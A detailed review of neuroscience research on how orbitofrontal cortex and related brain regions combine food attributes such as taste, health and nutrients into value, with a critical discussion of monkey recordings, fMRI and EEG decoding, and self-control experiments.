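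Single-neuron recordings can show whether individual cells combine attributes. In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad published recordings from the central OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. Each offer had two attributes, the type of juice and its amount. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple, and researchers can express the value of every offer in the same unit.

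Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of cells from that experiment. *Offer value* cells followed the value of one of the two juices, *chosen value* cells followed the value of the juice the monkey took, and *taste* cells signaled which juice it took. The value cells' responses did not depend on which side a juice was on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. A chosen value cell should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, so it passes a version of the indifference test.

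In another experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female macaques, and OFC neurons followed the value implied by this trade. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory also varied the type, quantity and probability of juice together. Early results indicated that OFC neurons reflected all three, and Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa published the work in 2014. These results are good evidence that the neurons integrate attributes, but they don't show that the attributes are added. A large drink with no chance of arriving is worth nothing, so quantity and probability must multiply, at least roughly.

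The pattern does not extend to rodents, in which different groups of OFC cells encode the quantity of food and the delay before it arrives. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that rodent and primate OFC may not be equivalent, or that the experiments differed too much to compare.

In the original juice experiment, each offer contained only one juice, so the monkey never had to combine two rewards within one option. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered two monkeys bundles of two juices. They held one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each half the time. In one case, a monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a mixture of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape.

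On a graph whose axes show the amounts of the two juices, all the bundles that a monkey finds equally good lie on what economists call an *indifference curve*. Better bundles lie on curves farther from the origin. The researchers measured 545 points of indifference and fitted 30 curves to them. A neuron that carries integrated value should fire equally for all the bundles on one curve and change its firing steadily from one curve to the next.

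Many OFC neurons responded according to the monkey's preferences rather than the amount of a single attribute. In one example, the monkey preferred a bundle that contained less blackcurrant than a second bundle and less grape than a third. The recorded neuron responded most to the preferred bundle. A neuron that tracked only blackcurrant would have responded most to the second bundle, and one that tracked only grape would have responded most to the third.

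Pastor-Bernier and colleagues counted a neuron as carrying integrated value if it responded to both juices and its activity changed steadily across indifference curves but not significantly along a curve. When the monkeys chose between two bundles, 152 of the 391 neurons active in the task (39%) met these conditions. Another 57 (15%) would pass the response test but fail the indifference test, because their activity also changed along the curves, so they responded to the particular mixture as well as to value.

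The researchers also ran a ratio test. They divided each neuron's sensitivity to one juice by its sensitivity to the other, and compared this ratio (the neuronal slope) with the slope of the monkey's indifference curves (the behavioral slope). For all five pairs of juices, the average neuronal slope was within the margin of error of the behavioral slope. The match was looser in individual cases, where the correlation between the two slopes was only about 0.37.

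The evidence from the indifference curves is somewhat circular. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues selected neurons whose activity did not vary significantly along a curve, then found that a decoder could not use these neurons to distinguish bundles on the same curve. That failure was expected given how the neurons were selected. They report that the decoder also failed with unselected neurons, which selection cannot explain. This result is puzzling, because many OFC neurons tracked only one of the juices and should have helped a decoder distinguish the bundles. The decoder may have been too weak to detect small differences.

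When the monkeys chose between two bundles, the researchers found 223 of these one-juice neurons and 152 neurons that carried integrated value. The pooled responses of the one-juice neurons alone closely followed the monkeys' indifference curves, including their curvature. A voxel signal that reflected only the pooled activity of these cells would therefore have passed all three tests, although none of the cells combined the two juices.

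The curvature is compatible with addition. A weighted sum of two amounts has straight indifference lines, but if each extra drop of a juice is worth less than the last, adding the values of the two juices produces curved lines. With V = √a + √b, for example, the bundles (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4) all have a value of 2 but do not lie on a straight line.

Changes in hunger and thirst can alter the weights without altering the options. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page about his laboratory's research, reports that as monkeys kept drinking bundles of blackcurrant and grape juice, they tired of the grape juice sooner than of the blackcurrant and would give up less and less blackcurrant to get it. Their indifference curves became flatter, and the responses of OFC neurons followed the new curves. This makes it hard to argue that the neurons respond to a physical property of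 the juice, such as sweetness, that happened to match the monkeys' preferences.

Juices in a bundle may still be a special case because, unlike healthiness, each is a reward that the monkey could enjoy by itself. Perkins and Rich gave each attribute of a drink its own visual cue and found that OFC neurons tracked the attribute the monkey was looking at rather than the value of the whole drink.

### One scale for different kinds of goods

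If the brain combines attributes into one value, its value signal for a chocolate bar should resemble its signal for an equally valued book. Many imaging studies have found vmPFC activity that rises with the value of food, money and consumer goods. But this activity could come from separate groups of neurons within the same voxels, one for each kind of good.

A 2013 imaging experiment tested this using the pattern of activity across voxels. Thirteen people bid up to €4 for an 80% chance of getting a food, a sum of money or a "trinket" (an inedible consumer item). The researchers first removed the overall rise in activity with value, leaving only the pattern. They then trained a classifier to tell high-value from low-value items of one kind and tested it on another. If food and trinkets had unrelated value codes, a classifier trained on foods would not work on trinkets.

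In a part of medial prefrontal cortex above the orbital surface, classifiers performed better than chance for all six combinations of training and test goods. In medial OFC, the codes were specific to the kind of good. Classifiers could detect the value of foods toward the back of the region and the value of trinkets toward the front, but training on one did not help with the other. The researchers found no money-specific code. They suggest that values specific to a kind of good form in medial OFC and feed into a general value in the area above it.

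The classifier that found the shared code might have learned to detect movement rather than value, because a bid of zero required no button press in this experiment. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they detected the general value signal only at a lenient statistical threshold. But they found it in older data from a task in which people responded on every trial, which makes movement an unlikely explanation. The classifier also distinguished only high from low values, so the shared code might be too coarse for choosing between a $2 chocolate bar and a $2.20 pen.

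### Changing the signal to change the choice

A neuron could track integrated value perfectly and still play no part in the decision, so testing whether it does requires interfering with the brain. In 2020, Ballesta and colleagues passed electrical current through the OFC of monkeys as they chose between juices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that the stimulation could either bias or disrupt the monkeys' decisions, depending on how the researchers applied it. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, the work established that offer values in OFC are causally linked to choices.

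Choices can reveal whether electrical stimulation changed the value of an offer or disrupted the comparison between offers. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If the current makes the grape juice seem more valuable, the monkey will want four drops of apple juice in exchange. If the current instead interferes with the comparison, the exchange rate stays at three, but the monkey chooses less consistently when the offers are close in value. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers.

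Damage to the region also affects choices. A monkey that has eaten its fill of one food will normally switch to another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to central OFC (areas 11 and 13) impairs this switching, but damage to medial OFC (area 14) does not. They also cite a study in which people with OFC damage more often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing fixed values could not produce these preferences, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

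Neither method shows where the brain combines the attributes. An electrode's current affects many cells at once, including those that track only one juice, and damage destroys all of them. The monkey lesions also raise a problem for the human evidence, because the region that mattered was central OFC, whereas the value signal in human scans usually appears closer to the midline. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a recent modeling paper, lists the division of labor between OFC and neighboring prefrontal areas as still under investigation.

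### A full sum outside the cortex

The clearest example of neurons that combine many attributes comes from the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain and far from the OFC. Even the most primitive living vertebrates have one. It strongly influences the neurons that release dopamine. Researchers have mainly studied its role in learning from disappointing outcomes, but *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations* (title shortened) examined it during choices.

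In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, monkeys chose between two gambles, each with four possible amounts of juice. Some gambles also came with advance information, a cue that revealed the outcome early. The monkeys could not use the cue to change the outcome, but they still gave up juice to see it. One animal gave up about 16% of the average reward, and people who played a similar game for money paid about 17%.

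The researchers fitted a value model to each monkey's choices, with weights for the amount of juice, the uncertainty, the delay and the information. The model also needed terms that multiplied attributes together, because information was worth more when the outcome was more uncertain and when the cue came longer before the outcome. The full value was a weighted sum of ten terms, several of which were such products.

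To measure how completely a neuron combined the attributes, the researchers fitted its activity twice. One fit allowed a separate sensitivity to each of the ten terms. The other allowed only one sensitivity, to the total value from the monkey's choices, which forces the ten terms into the same proportions as the behavioral weights. They then computed

index = variance explained by total value / variance explained by separate terms,

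after subtracting from each what chance alone would explain. This is a graded version of the ratio test. A neuron scores 1 if everything it signals about the attributes amounts to total value, and 0 if its responses are unrelated to total value.

They recorded 375 neurons in the lateral habenula and 294 in the pallidum, a region that sends signals to it. Among neurons that responded strongly to the attributes, most of those in the habenula had high scores, many close to 1, and fired less for better offers. Scores in the pallidum were spread fairly evenly from low to high. Some pallidal neurons responded only to the attributes of the juice, and others only to the information and whatever made it more valuable.

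If the experiment had varied only the juice, a juice-only pallidal neuron would have appeared to signal total value. Similarly, the OFC neurons that combined two juices, or juice and probability, could be signaling only part of the total value. They combined everything the researchers varied, but they might not have included another attribute if it had been tested.

Habenula activity also predicted choices beyond what the value model could. When a neuron responded as if an offer were worse than usual, the monkey was less likely to take it. When the researchers electrically stimulated the habenula during the second of the two offers, the monkeys also chose that offer less often, as if it had lost 0.164 ml of juice for one animal and 0.036 ml for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect. Some of the current may have acted on nerve fibers that only pass through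 the habenula.

The experiment did not record from the OFC, so it cannot show whether neurons there would have combined the same attributes. Earlier OFC recordings (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) suggest that they might not, because most of the neurons encoded information and reward separately. The cortex may therefore supply only partly combined values, and older structures beneath it may finish combining them.

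## Decoding individual attributes from brain activity

If the brain computes a food's value from its attributes, some part of the brain should carry information about each attribute. Decoding can detect this information if the neurons that encode each attribute are unevenly spread across voxels.

Suppose voxel A contains more taste neurons and voxel B more health neurons, so that

A = 0.6·taste + 0.4·health

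B = 0.4·taste + 0.6·health.

Adding the two voxels gives taste + health, which looks like an integrated value, while 3A − 2B leaves only taste and 3B − 2A leaves only health. A decoder searches for combinations like these, usually among hundreds of noisy voxels.

### Nutrients in orbitofrontal cortex

*Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex* (Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty, 2017) split food value into nutrients rather than taste and health. After fasting for three hours, 23 people lay in a scanner and bid $0, $1, $2 or $3 for each of 56 foods, four times per food. Outside the scanner, they then rated how much fat, carbohydrate, protein, vitamins, sugar and sodium each food contained. They did not know about the ratings while bidding, so the ratings could not have prompted them to think about nutrients.

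The researchers compared 64 linear models of value, one for each possible subset of the six nutrients. For each person and each model, they fitted the weights on 55 foods, predicted the bid for the remaining one, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every food. The best model used fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins. Protein and vitamins appeared in all ten of the best models, but sugar appeared in only four, probably because people's carbohydrate ratings already covered it. People's beliefs about the nutrients predicted their bids better than the true contents did, and calories were a poor predictor. Nobody rated taste, so some of these nutrients may stand in for it. For example, people may bid more for fatty foods because they are creamy.

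The researchers then tried to decode each nutrient from brain activity. They estimated every voxel's response to every food in each of the four scanning runs. For fat, they split the foods at each person's median rating and labeled them "high" or "low". They gave a linear classifier the responses and labels from three runs, and it looked for coefficients u that made

score = u0 + u1·x1 + u2·x2 + ...

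positive for high-fat foods and negative for low-fat ones, where each x is the response of one voxel. Finally, the classifier labeled the foods in the fourth run from brain activity alone. Each run took a turn as the test, and the average share of correct labels was the decoder's accuracy.

Testing on a separate run is essential. The lateral OFC region contained 2,325 voxels, but three runs provided only 84 response patterns. With so many more voxels than patterns, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training foods perfectly, even if their labels are random.

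Chance accuracy is 50%, because there are two labels. Four runs of 28 foods give 112 test patterns per person, so a guessing decoder's accuracy will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. Averaging over 23 people shrinks this to about 1 point. A group average of 53% can therefore be good evidence that a region carries some information, although a decoder with that accuracy would be nearly useless for telling what one person thinks of one food. Suzuki and colleagues also shuffled the labels 1,000 times and reran the analysis, which shows how accurate a decoder is when the labels are unrelated to brain activity.

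Value, meaning high versus low bids, was decodable from both medial and lateral OFC. All four nutrients were decodable from lateral OFC, but none were from medial OFC. The full set of nutrients was decodable only during the three seconds when people were looking at the food and could not yet bid. However, a significant result in one region and a nonsignificant result in the other are weaker evidence that the regions differ than a direct comparison of their decoding accuracies.

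### Checking what the decoder reads

To check that the nutrient decoders were not just detecting value, Suzuki and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of value from both the nutrient ratings and the voxel responses, then decoded what was left. Carbohydrate, protein and vitamins were still decodable in lateral OFC, while fat narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Classifiers trained on a nutrient also failed to predict value. The regression removed only linear effects, so a curved relationship between fat and value could remain.

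The lateral region was also more than four times the size of the medial one, which had 533 voxels, and more voxels can hold more information. The researchers therefore drew connected clusters of about the medial region's size from lateral OFC, and could still decode the four nutrients from them.

The decoder may also have recognized individual foods rather than nutrients. Every food appeared in two of the four runs, so each test food had also been in the training data. If yogurt has its own pattern of activity, a classifier could link that pattern to "high protein" even if the brain had no general code for protein. To check this, Suzuki and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the foods and tested it on the other half. It could still predict fat, carbohydrate and vitamins, but its prediction of protein fell just short of significance.

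Foods with similar nutrients also tend to look alike, so the researchers measured eight simple features of the photographs, such as brightness, contrast and the amount of green. They could not decode any of these features from OFC, although contrast and green came close to significance in lateral OFC (p = 0.06 for both). All eight were decodable in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, and a whole-brain search showed that all four nutrients were decodable there too. Visual cortex is unlikely to represent nutrient content itself, so the nutrient result there probably reflects how the foods looked. The visual control is therefore important for the OFC result as well, but eight simple features do not capture everything about a food's appearance.

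Suzuki and colleagues looked for shared patterns by training a classifier on one nutrient and testing it on another, as in the 2013 experiment with foods and trinkets. Accuracy was near chance for every pair except fat and vitamins, where it was significantly below chance. The classifier trained on fat tended to label foods as high in vitamins when people thought they were low in them.

People believed that fatty foods contain few vitamins, and the two ratings correlated at about −0.44. If both ratings follow a normal distribution, the share of foods that are on the same side of both medians is

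½ + arcsin(r)/π,

which is about 36% when r = −0.44. A classifier that detected fat perfectly and nothing else would therefore be right about vitamins only 36% of the time. The below-chance result could mean that lateral OFC has a single pattern running from fatty foods to vitamin-rich ones. It could also mean that there are two patterns, which the classifier could not separate because few foods were high in both.

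To decide between these explanations, the researchers repeatedly drew 42 of the 56 foods so that the correlation between fat and vitamins was weaker than −0.3. They could still decode each nutrient, and the below-chance transfer disappeared, so they concluded that fat and vitamins have different patterns. This conclusion seems too strong. Even with a correlation of −0.25, a perfect fat classifier would be right about vitamins only 42% of the time, so accuracy should have stayed somewhat below chance under either explanation. The reduced data were probably too noisy to show this. The OFC may code fat and vitamins separately, or it may code something more like "junk food versus vegetables".

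Suzuki and colleagues propose that lateral OFC represents the nutrients and medial OFC combines them into a value. In support of this, they found that while people were valuing a food, activity in the medial value area became more strongly coupled to the lateral areas for all four nutrients. A value area in lateral OFC showed this coupling for only two. As in the T-shirt experiment by Lim and colleagues, coupling does not show which region influences the other. The proposal also does not explain why lateral OFC carries a value signal, though Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the signal may be feedback from medial OFC.

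Changing people's hunger provides separate evidence that lateral OFC represents more than value. In *Coexistence of sensory qualities and value representations in human orbitofrontal cortex* (2022), people rated photographs of 128 foods before and after a meal. Lateral OFC activity patterns for the same foods changed after the meal, and changes in how much people liked the foods did not explain this. The study's interpretation is that the region also represents sensory qualities, which people imagine differently when they are full.

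### Taste and health

Taste and health do not show the same split between lateral and medial OFC. Xue, Foerde and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Representations of Food-Related Attributes in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, scanned 21 healthy women and 20 women with anorexia nervosa while they rated the taste and health of 76 foods. In each group, both attributes could be decoded from lateral and medial OFC, with no significant difference in accuracy between the two regions. Xue and colleagues suggest that taste and health, unlike protein, are judgments that already combine many features of a food. If so, medial OFC may carry partial values rather than raw attributes.

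A decoder might also have picked up the finger movements each woman made when rating the foods, because "tasty" was always at the same end of her scale. Xue and colleagues modeled the button presses separately and found that their decoders did not predict whether the women later chose the food on the right. Suzuki and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the keys on every trial.

People may also think about health only because a researcher has asked them to. Londerée and Wagner (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously encodes food health and contains more distinct representations*, avoided this by asking 18 people only whether they liked or disliked each food. The participants saw 140 photographs from 28 categories, such as apples, cakes and salads, and rated the categories on taste and health after the scan. The researchers chose the categories so that the two ratings would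 be unrelated, and their average correlation was 0.01.

Representational similarity analysis needs no classifier. For every pair of categories, researchers measure how much the patterns of brain activity differ, then check whether pairs that differ more on an attribute also differ more in the brain. In left OFC, this analysis showed that foods that differed more in healthiness had more different patterns, which suggests that the region codes health even when no one mentions it.

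Taste gave the opposite result, with foods of similar tastiness producing more different activity patterns. Londerée and Wagner then found that patterns became more distinct as foods became tastier. For example, the patterns for fries and cake differed more than those for tomatoes and rice cakes. A single scale from bad to good taste would not produce this result. People may know the foods they love in more detail, much as a beer enthusiast can distinguish ales that taste the same to other people.

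A model of early visual processing did not explain these results, and three visual areas showed no sign of coding taste or health. Fat content is harder to rule out because people's ratings of it correlated at −0.63 with their ratings of healthiness. The "health" code could therefore represent fat, or something else that distinguishes foods like burgers from foods like green peppers.

### Pleasant and unpleasant odors

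Including disliked items helps separate value from arousal, and *valence* (how good or bad something is) from *salience* (how strongly it matters in either direction). Nearly all the foods in these experiments were ones people are willing to eat, so the decoders could have been detecting either valence or salience.

In *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) used odors to separate pleasantness from salience. They analyzed about 18 hours of scanning from each of three people, who smelled 160 odors over more than 4,300 trials and rated their pleasantness from −10 to +10. They defined salience as the rating without its sign, so odors rated −10 and +10 are equally salient.

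The first analysis decoded pleasantness separately for pleasant and unpleasant odors. One decoder was trained only on pleasant odors to distinguish the very pleasant from the mildly pleasant, and a second did the same for unpleasant odors. In OFC, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19 for pleasant odors and 0.21 for unpleasant ones. In vmPFC, it was about 0.16 for both. Pleasantness could also be decoded from the amygdala and from piriform cortex, which receives smell signals early, with higher accuracy for unpleasant odors.

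They then trained the decoder on pleasant odors and tested it on unpleasant ones, and vice versa. Suppose some pattern in the OFC grows with salience, and ratings are rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Among pleasant odors, a stronger pattern means a better smell, so a decoder trained on them would predict +0.8 for an odor rated −0.8, but only +0.1 for one rated −0.1. The worse smell would get the better prediction, making the correlation between predicted and actual ratings negative. If the pattern followed valence instead, the correlation would be positive, and if pleasant and unpleasant odors had unrelated patterns, it would be about zero.

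The correlation in the OFC was −0.068, significantly below zero. The correlations in piriform cortex, the amygdala and vmPFC were slightly negative, but not significantly so. When Sagar and colleagues divided the ventral prefrontal cortex into smaller areas, only area 11 showed a significant effect. They conclude that early smell areas code pleasant and unpleasant odors separately, and that the OFC combines them into one code for salience.

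The shared code is weak. A correlation of −0.068 accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 4% for the decoders that stayed within one kind of odor, so most of the usable information in the OFC did not transfer between kinds. A region could also contain both a valence pattern and a salience pattern, whose opposite effects on the correlation would partly cancel out. The significance tests treated trials as independent, although each odor came up about 27 times, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. With only three participants, it is unclear how common this code is across people.

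Even so, the finding complicates the evidence for value signals in the OFC. Area 11 is part of the region that Rangel and Clithero call vmPFC, and any experiment that used only appealing snacks could not tell a salience code there from a value code. Other studies have found shared codes for good and bad outcomes in ventral prefrontal cortex when people were making decisions. The participants in the odor study only smelled and rated odors, so the OFC may code salience for smells and value for choices.

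### When attributes become decodable

fMRI is too slow to show whether the brain processes taste before health. Electroencephalography (EEG) can show this because it records scalp voltages every few milliseconds, though it gives little information about where in the brain they come from. An EEG decoder works like an fMRI decoder but uses electrodes instead of voxels, and researchers train a separate one for each short time window.

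The order in which taste and health become decodable seems to depend on the task. In the first experiment of *Decoding explicit and implicit representations of health and taste attributes of foods* (Schubert, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2021), 37 people rated foods on taste in some blocks and health in others. Taste became decodable 530 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and health at 640. In the second experiment, people decided how much they wanted to eat each snack, and health became decodable first, at 530 milliseconds, followed by taste at 740 and the strength of the decision at 830.

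The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the first period of taste decoding was not significant after correction for the number of time slices tested. The period that remained significant began at 1,120 milliseconds, after the decision could already be decoded. Schubert and colleagues also point out that the snacks varied more in healthiness than in taste, which makes health easier to decode. Only 55 of the 89 participants had taste ratings that varied enough to analyze, compared with 85 for health.

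Two papers from 2026 used larger sets of attributes or people. *Characterising the neural time-courses of food attribute representations* (2026) compared EEG from 110 people with ratings of 12 attributes by a separate group of 421, and found that the brain represents the attributes in parallel, over similar periods. *How the Brain Weighs Food in the Blink of an Eye*, a summary of that work, puts these periods at around 200 milliseconds and from about 400 to 650 milliseconds. Chae, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Dataset of Human Electroencephalographic and Behavioural Responses to Food Images*, released recordings from 117 people looking at 120 foods. Health and taste ratings could both be decoded while participants looked at each picture, although they learned only afterwards whether they would judge the food's health, its taste or their willingness to eat it. The two papers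 probably share most of their recordings, so they should not count as independent evidence.

Chae and colleagues point out that many healthy foods are green vegetables and that simple visual features reliably affect early EEG signals. Some of the information decoded at 200 milliseconds may therefore be about color and shape. Also, as with the mouse-tracking results, one attribute may seem to appear earlier than another only because its signal is stronger.

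### From decodable to used

In Londerée and Wagner's experiment, left OFC encoded healthiness even though it mattered little to participants' preferences on average. Its average correlation was only 0.07 with liking and 0.03 with willingness to eat the food. Similarly, Suzuki and colleagues could decode sugar from lateral OFC although the best model of the bids left it out. This case is weaker because sugar goes along with carbohydrate, which the model included.

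A more direct test of whether the brain uses an attribute is whether the decoder's output predicts choices. Xue and colleagues applied their taste and health decoders to brain activity from a later task, in which the women chose between a neutral food and a series of others. In healthy women, stronger health signals in the OFC were not associated with a stronger preference for healthy foods, and the same was true of taste. The link between health signals and preference was significantly stronger in the women with anorexia. The taste result may be an artifact of the method, because 10 of the 21 healthy women liked the foods so much that their "high taste" group contained only foods with the top rating. *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction* reports a similar result with EEG. When people focused on health, a signal at 200 to 400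 milliseconds tracked the healthiness of the food, but its strength did not predict how much more weight a person gave to health.

The two-voxel example also shows how easily fine mixing can hide an attribute from a decoder. If each voxel adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, recovering taste as 3A − 2B gives noise of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If the neurons are mixed more evenly, so that A is 51% taste and 49% health and B is the reverse, recovering taste takes 25.5A − 24.5B, and the noise rises to about 35. The sum A + B is as easy to read as before, with noise of about 1.4. A region of finely mixed single-attribute neurons would therefore seem to contain value but no attributes. Suzuki and colleagues found this pattern in medial OFC, but it could arise whether or not the region combines nutrients.

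*A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* notes that in macaque OFC, neurons that respond to the thickness of food in the mouth are intermingled with neurons that respond to its slipperiness, and that fMRI cannot recover this level of detail. The study's human scans were sensitive to both properties, but decoding could not fully separate them.

A decoder's accuracy is also a poor measure of how much weight the brain gives an attribute. Suppose the decoder's scores for "high" and "low" foods differ by d on average, and each score contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

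accuracy = Φ(d / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Let taste have a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.4, so that d is 2 for taste and 0.8 for health. If taste neurons are evenly mixed and σ is 16, taste is decodable with 52.5% accuracy. If health neurons form clusters and σ is 3.2, the accuracy for health is 55%. The less important attribute is easier to decode. Accuracy also depends on the size of the region, the smoothing of the images and the amount of data, as Xue and colleagues caution.

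Real data show the same mismatch. In Schubert and colleagues' second experiment, one extra point of taste changed the decision about ten times as much as one extra point of health, yet health could be decoded earlier and more easily. The decoder's coefficients are also an unreliable guide to how each voxel responds to an attribute. In 3A − 2B, voxel B has a coefficient of −2 even though its activity rises with taste, because subtracting B cancels out health.

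Comparing one attribute in the same region under different conditions avoids some of these problems, because the layout of the neurons stays the same. Decoding accuracy can then change with the attribute's weight in choices, as *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* found for healthiness in lateral prefrontal cortex when people focused on health.

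## Testing how self-control and instructions change the weights

A regression weight is only a summary of someone's choices. If the brain computes value by weighting attributes, making a person care more about health should change some signal in her brain, even if the foods and her ratings of them stay the same. Some researchers have looked for this signal by comparing people who resist tempting food with people who give in, and others by telling people what to think about while choosing.

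### Dieters who resist and dieters who give in

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned people who said they were on a diet. The dieters rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. For each dieter, the researchers picked a reference food that the dieter had rated as neutral on both. The dieter then chose between the reference and each of the other foods on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". The researchers used the strength of the answer to measure how much the dieter valued the food.

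The researchers then divided the dieters according to their choices. The 19 "self-controllers" used both taste and health, and turned down most foods that were tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone.

In both groups, vmPFC activity rose with the value of the food. It rose with both taste and health ratings in the self-controllers, but only with taste ratings in the others. Across all 37 people, the more health ratings influenced a person's choices, the more they influenced that person's vmPFC activity.

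Much of this result follows from how the researchers formed the groups. People in one group gave health a weight close to zero, and people in the other gave it a larger weight. Any signal that follows choices, including one for which button the person is about to press, must therefore respond to health in the second group and not in the first. Hare and colleagues also measured the sensitivities in the vmPFC voxels that best tracked each person's choices, which favors the same result.

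The group difference counts against a rival theory from McClure and colleagues, in which a shortsighted valuation system that includes vmPFC competes with a more patient one that includes dlPFC. If that theory were right, vmPFC activity should track taste in everyone, and self-controllers should resist chocolate because the patient system overrides the shortsighted one. Instead, health affected vmPFC activity in the self-controllers, and dlPFC activity did not correlate with health ratings. This is reasonable evidence for a shared value signal, but it doesn't show that anyone's weights changed, because the self-controllers may always have cared more about health.

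Hare and colleagues also tried to explain how health comes to affect the vmPFC signal. Left dlPFC was more active when dieters resisted temptation than when they gave in, and during successful resistance it was more active in self-controllers than in the others. They propose that dlPFC adjusts the value signal in vmPFC, but they found no direct coupling between the two regions. When self-controllers considered unhealthy foods, dlPFC activity was negatively coupled to activity in a neighboring area, the left inferior frontal gyrus, which was positively coupled to vmPFC. dlPFC could influence vmPFC through this area, but the two correlations do not establish that a signal travels from dlPFC to vmPFC.

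### Telling people what to consider

A better test is to change the same person's goal. In a 2011 experiment from the same laboratory, 33 people who were not dieting decided whether to eat each of 180 foods. Before every ten choices, the experimenters told them to consider the food's healthiness, its taste, or whatever came naturally to mind, and stressed that they should always choose what they preferred. People agreed to eat 34% of the foods when considering health and 50% when choosing naturally. Considering taste made little difference, probably because they already gave it so much weight.

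People whose choices became more sensitive to health when they considered it also had larger increases in vmPFC's sensitivity to health. This is stronger evidence than the difference between dieters, because each person was compared with herself. The researchers found no such relationship for taste. They also compared models of how vmPFC and three lateral prefrontal areas influence one another. In the best model, activity in two of the lateral areas strengthened the connection between vmPFC and the third, whose activity followed health ratings. But every model assumed that taste enters the network through vmPFC and health through dlPFC, so the comparison could not test that assumption.

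Hutcherson, Plassmann, Gross and Rangel (2012) proposed another mechanism, in which regulating a food choice shifts control of behavior between value systems in vmPFC and dlPFC. A person could then refuse cake even if her vmPFC signal for it were unchanged, because that signal would have less influence on her behavior. The 2009 dieters had seemed to rely on vmPFC alone. According to Medical Xpress (2012), the researchers speculated that dieters are so used to self-control that their brains no longer show a struggle, and that other people might improve with practice. Testing this would require following people as they learn to diet. Being on a diet doesn't guarantee self-control, since nearly half of the 2009 dieters chose by taste alone.

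The timing of brain activity can help separate these mechanisms. In *Temporally Dissociable Mechanisms of Self-Control* (2013), Harris, Hare and Rangel analyzed EEG recordings from 28 people who made food choices in two sessions a few weeks apart. In the first session, people chose naturally and relied almost entirely on taste. At the start of the second, the researchers weighed them and offered them $100 for losing less than a pound over the next week or so, but only $50 for losing a pound or more, to discourage crash diets. In that session, people used both taste and healthiness to choose.

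EEG signals began to track the value of a food about 400 milliseconds after its picture appeared. From about 450 milliseconds, the signals were more sensitive to health in the paid session than in the natural one. Their sensitivity to taste barely differed between sessions, even though taste had less weight in people's choices in the paid session.

Much earlier, at 150 to 200 milliseconds, the visual response at the back of the head was weaker when people went on to resist temptation than when they gave in. Harris and colleagues interpret this as a filter that dampens the processing of tempting foods before the brain values them. The evidence is indirect, because they sorted the trials by what people eventually chose. The most tempting foods probably ended up among the failures more often, and their pictures may have differed too, so the foods themselves could explain the effect. The effect's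 absence in the natural session counts against this explanation, but people's choices would have sorted the foods differently there.

The EEG data provide only weak evidence that dlPFC acts on vmPFC. Harris and colleagues tested whether earlier activity in one region helped predict later activity in the other. They found no significant links over the full period from 450 to 650 milliseconds. When they analyzed each half separately, dlPFC activity did predict vmPFC activity in the second half. In EEG data, "dlPFC" and "vmPFC" also refer only to broad areas.

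The healthier choices may reflect changes in how people rated the foods as well as changed weights. In the second session, people rated the foods again, and their average taste and health ratings were both slightly lower. If chocolate seems less delicious to a dieter, its value falls even if the dieter's weight on taste stays the same. Harris and colleagues conclude that both changes occurred but that the weights mattered more, since the ratings changed only slightly.

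### The same foods under three goals

Tusche and Hutcherson (2018) tested how goals affect single attributes in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*. They analyzed data from 36 people who chose between each of 90 foods and a default food they had rated neutral on taste and health. People saw each food three times, once while choosing naturally, once while focusing on health, and once while focusing on taste. They made healthy choices 44% of the time when choosing naturally, 79% when focusing on health, and 42% when focusing on taste.

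The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, separately for each goal. The table shows the average weights, along with the weighted sum for a food that is one point tastier and one point less healthy than the default.

| Goal | Taste weight | Health weight | Weighted sum for the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose naturally | 0.0163 | −0.0003 | 0.0166 |
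| Focus on health | 0.0044 | 0.0121 | −0.0077 |
| Focus on taste | 0.0167 | −0.0019 | 0.0186 |

When people choose naturally, the sum is

0.0163·(+1) + (−0.0003)·(−1) = 0.0163 + 0.0003 = 0.0166.

Evidence therefore tends to build up toward accepting the food. When they focus on health, the sum is

0.0044 − 0.0121 = −0.0077,

and the evidence tends toward refusing it. These numbers are small because they describe how much evidence each small step of the model adds, and many steps make up a decision.

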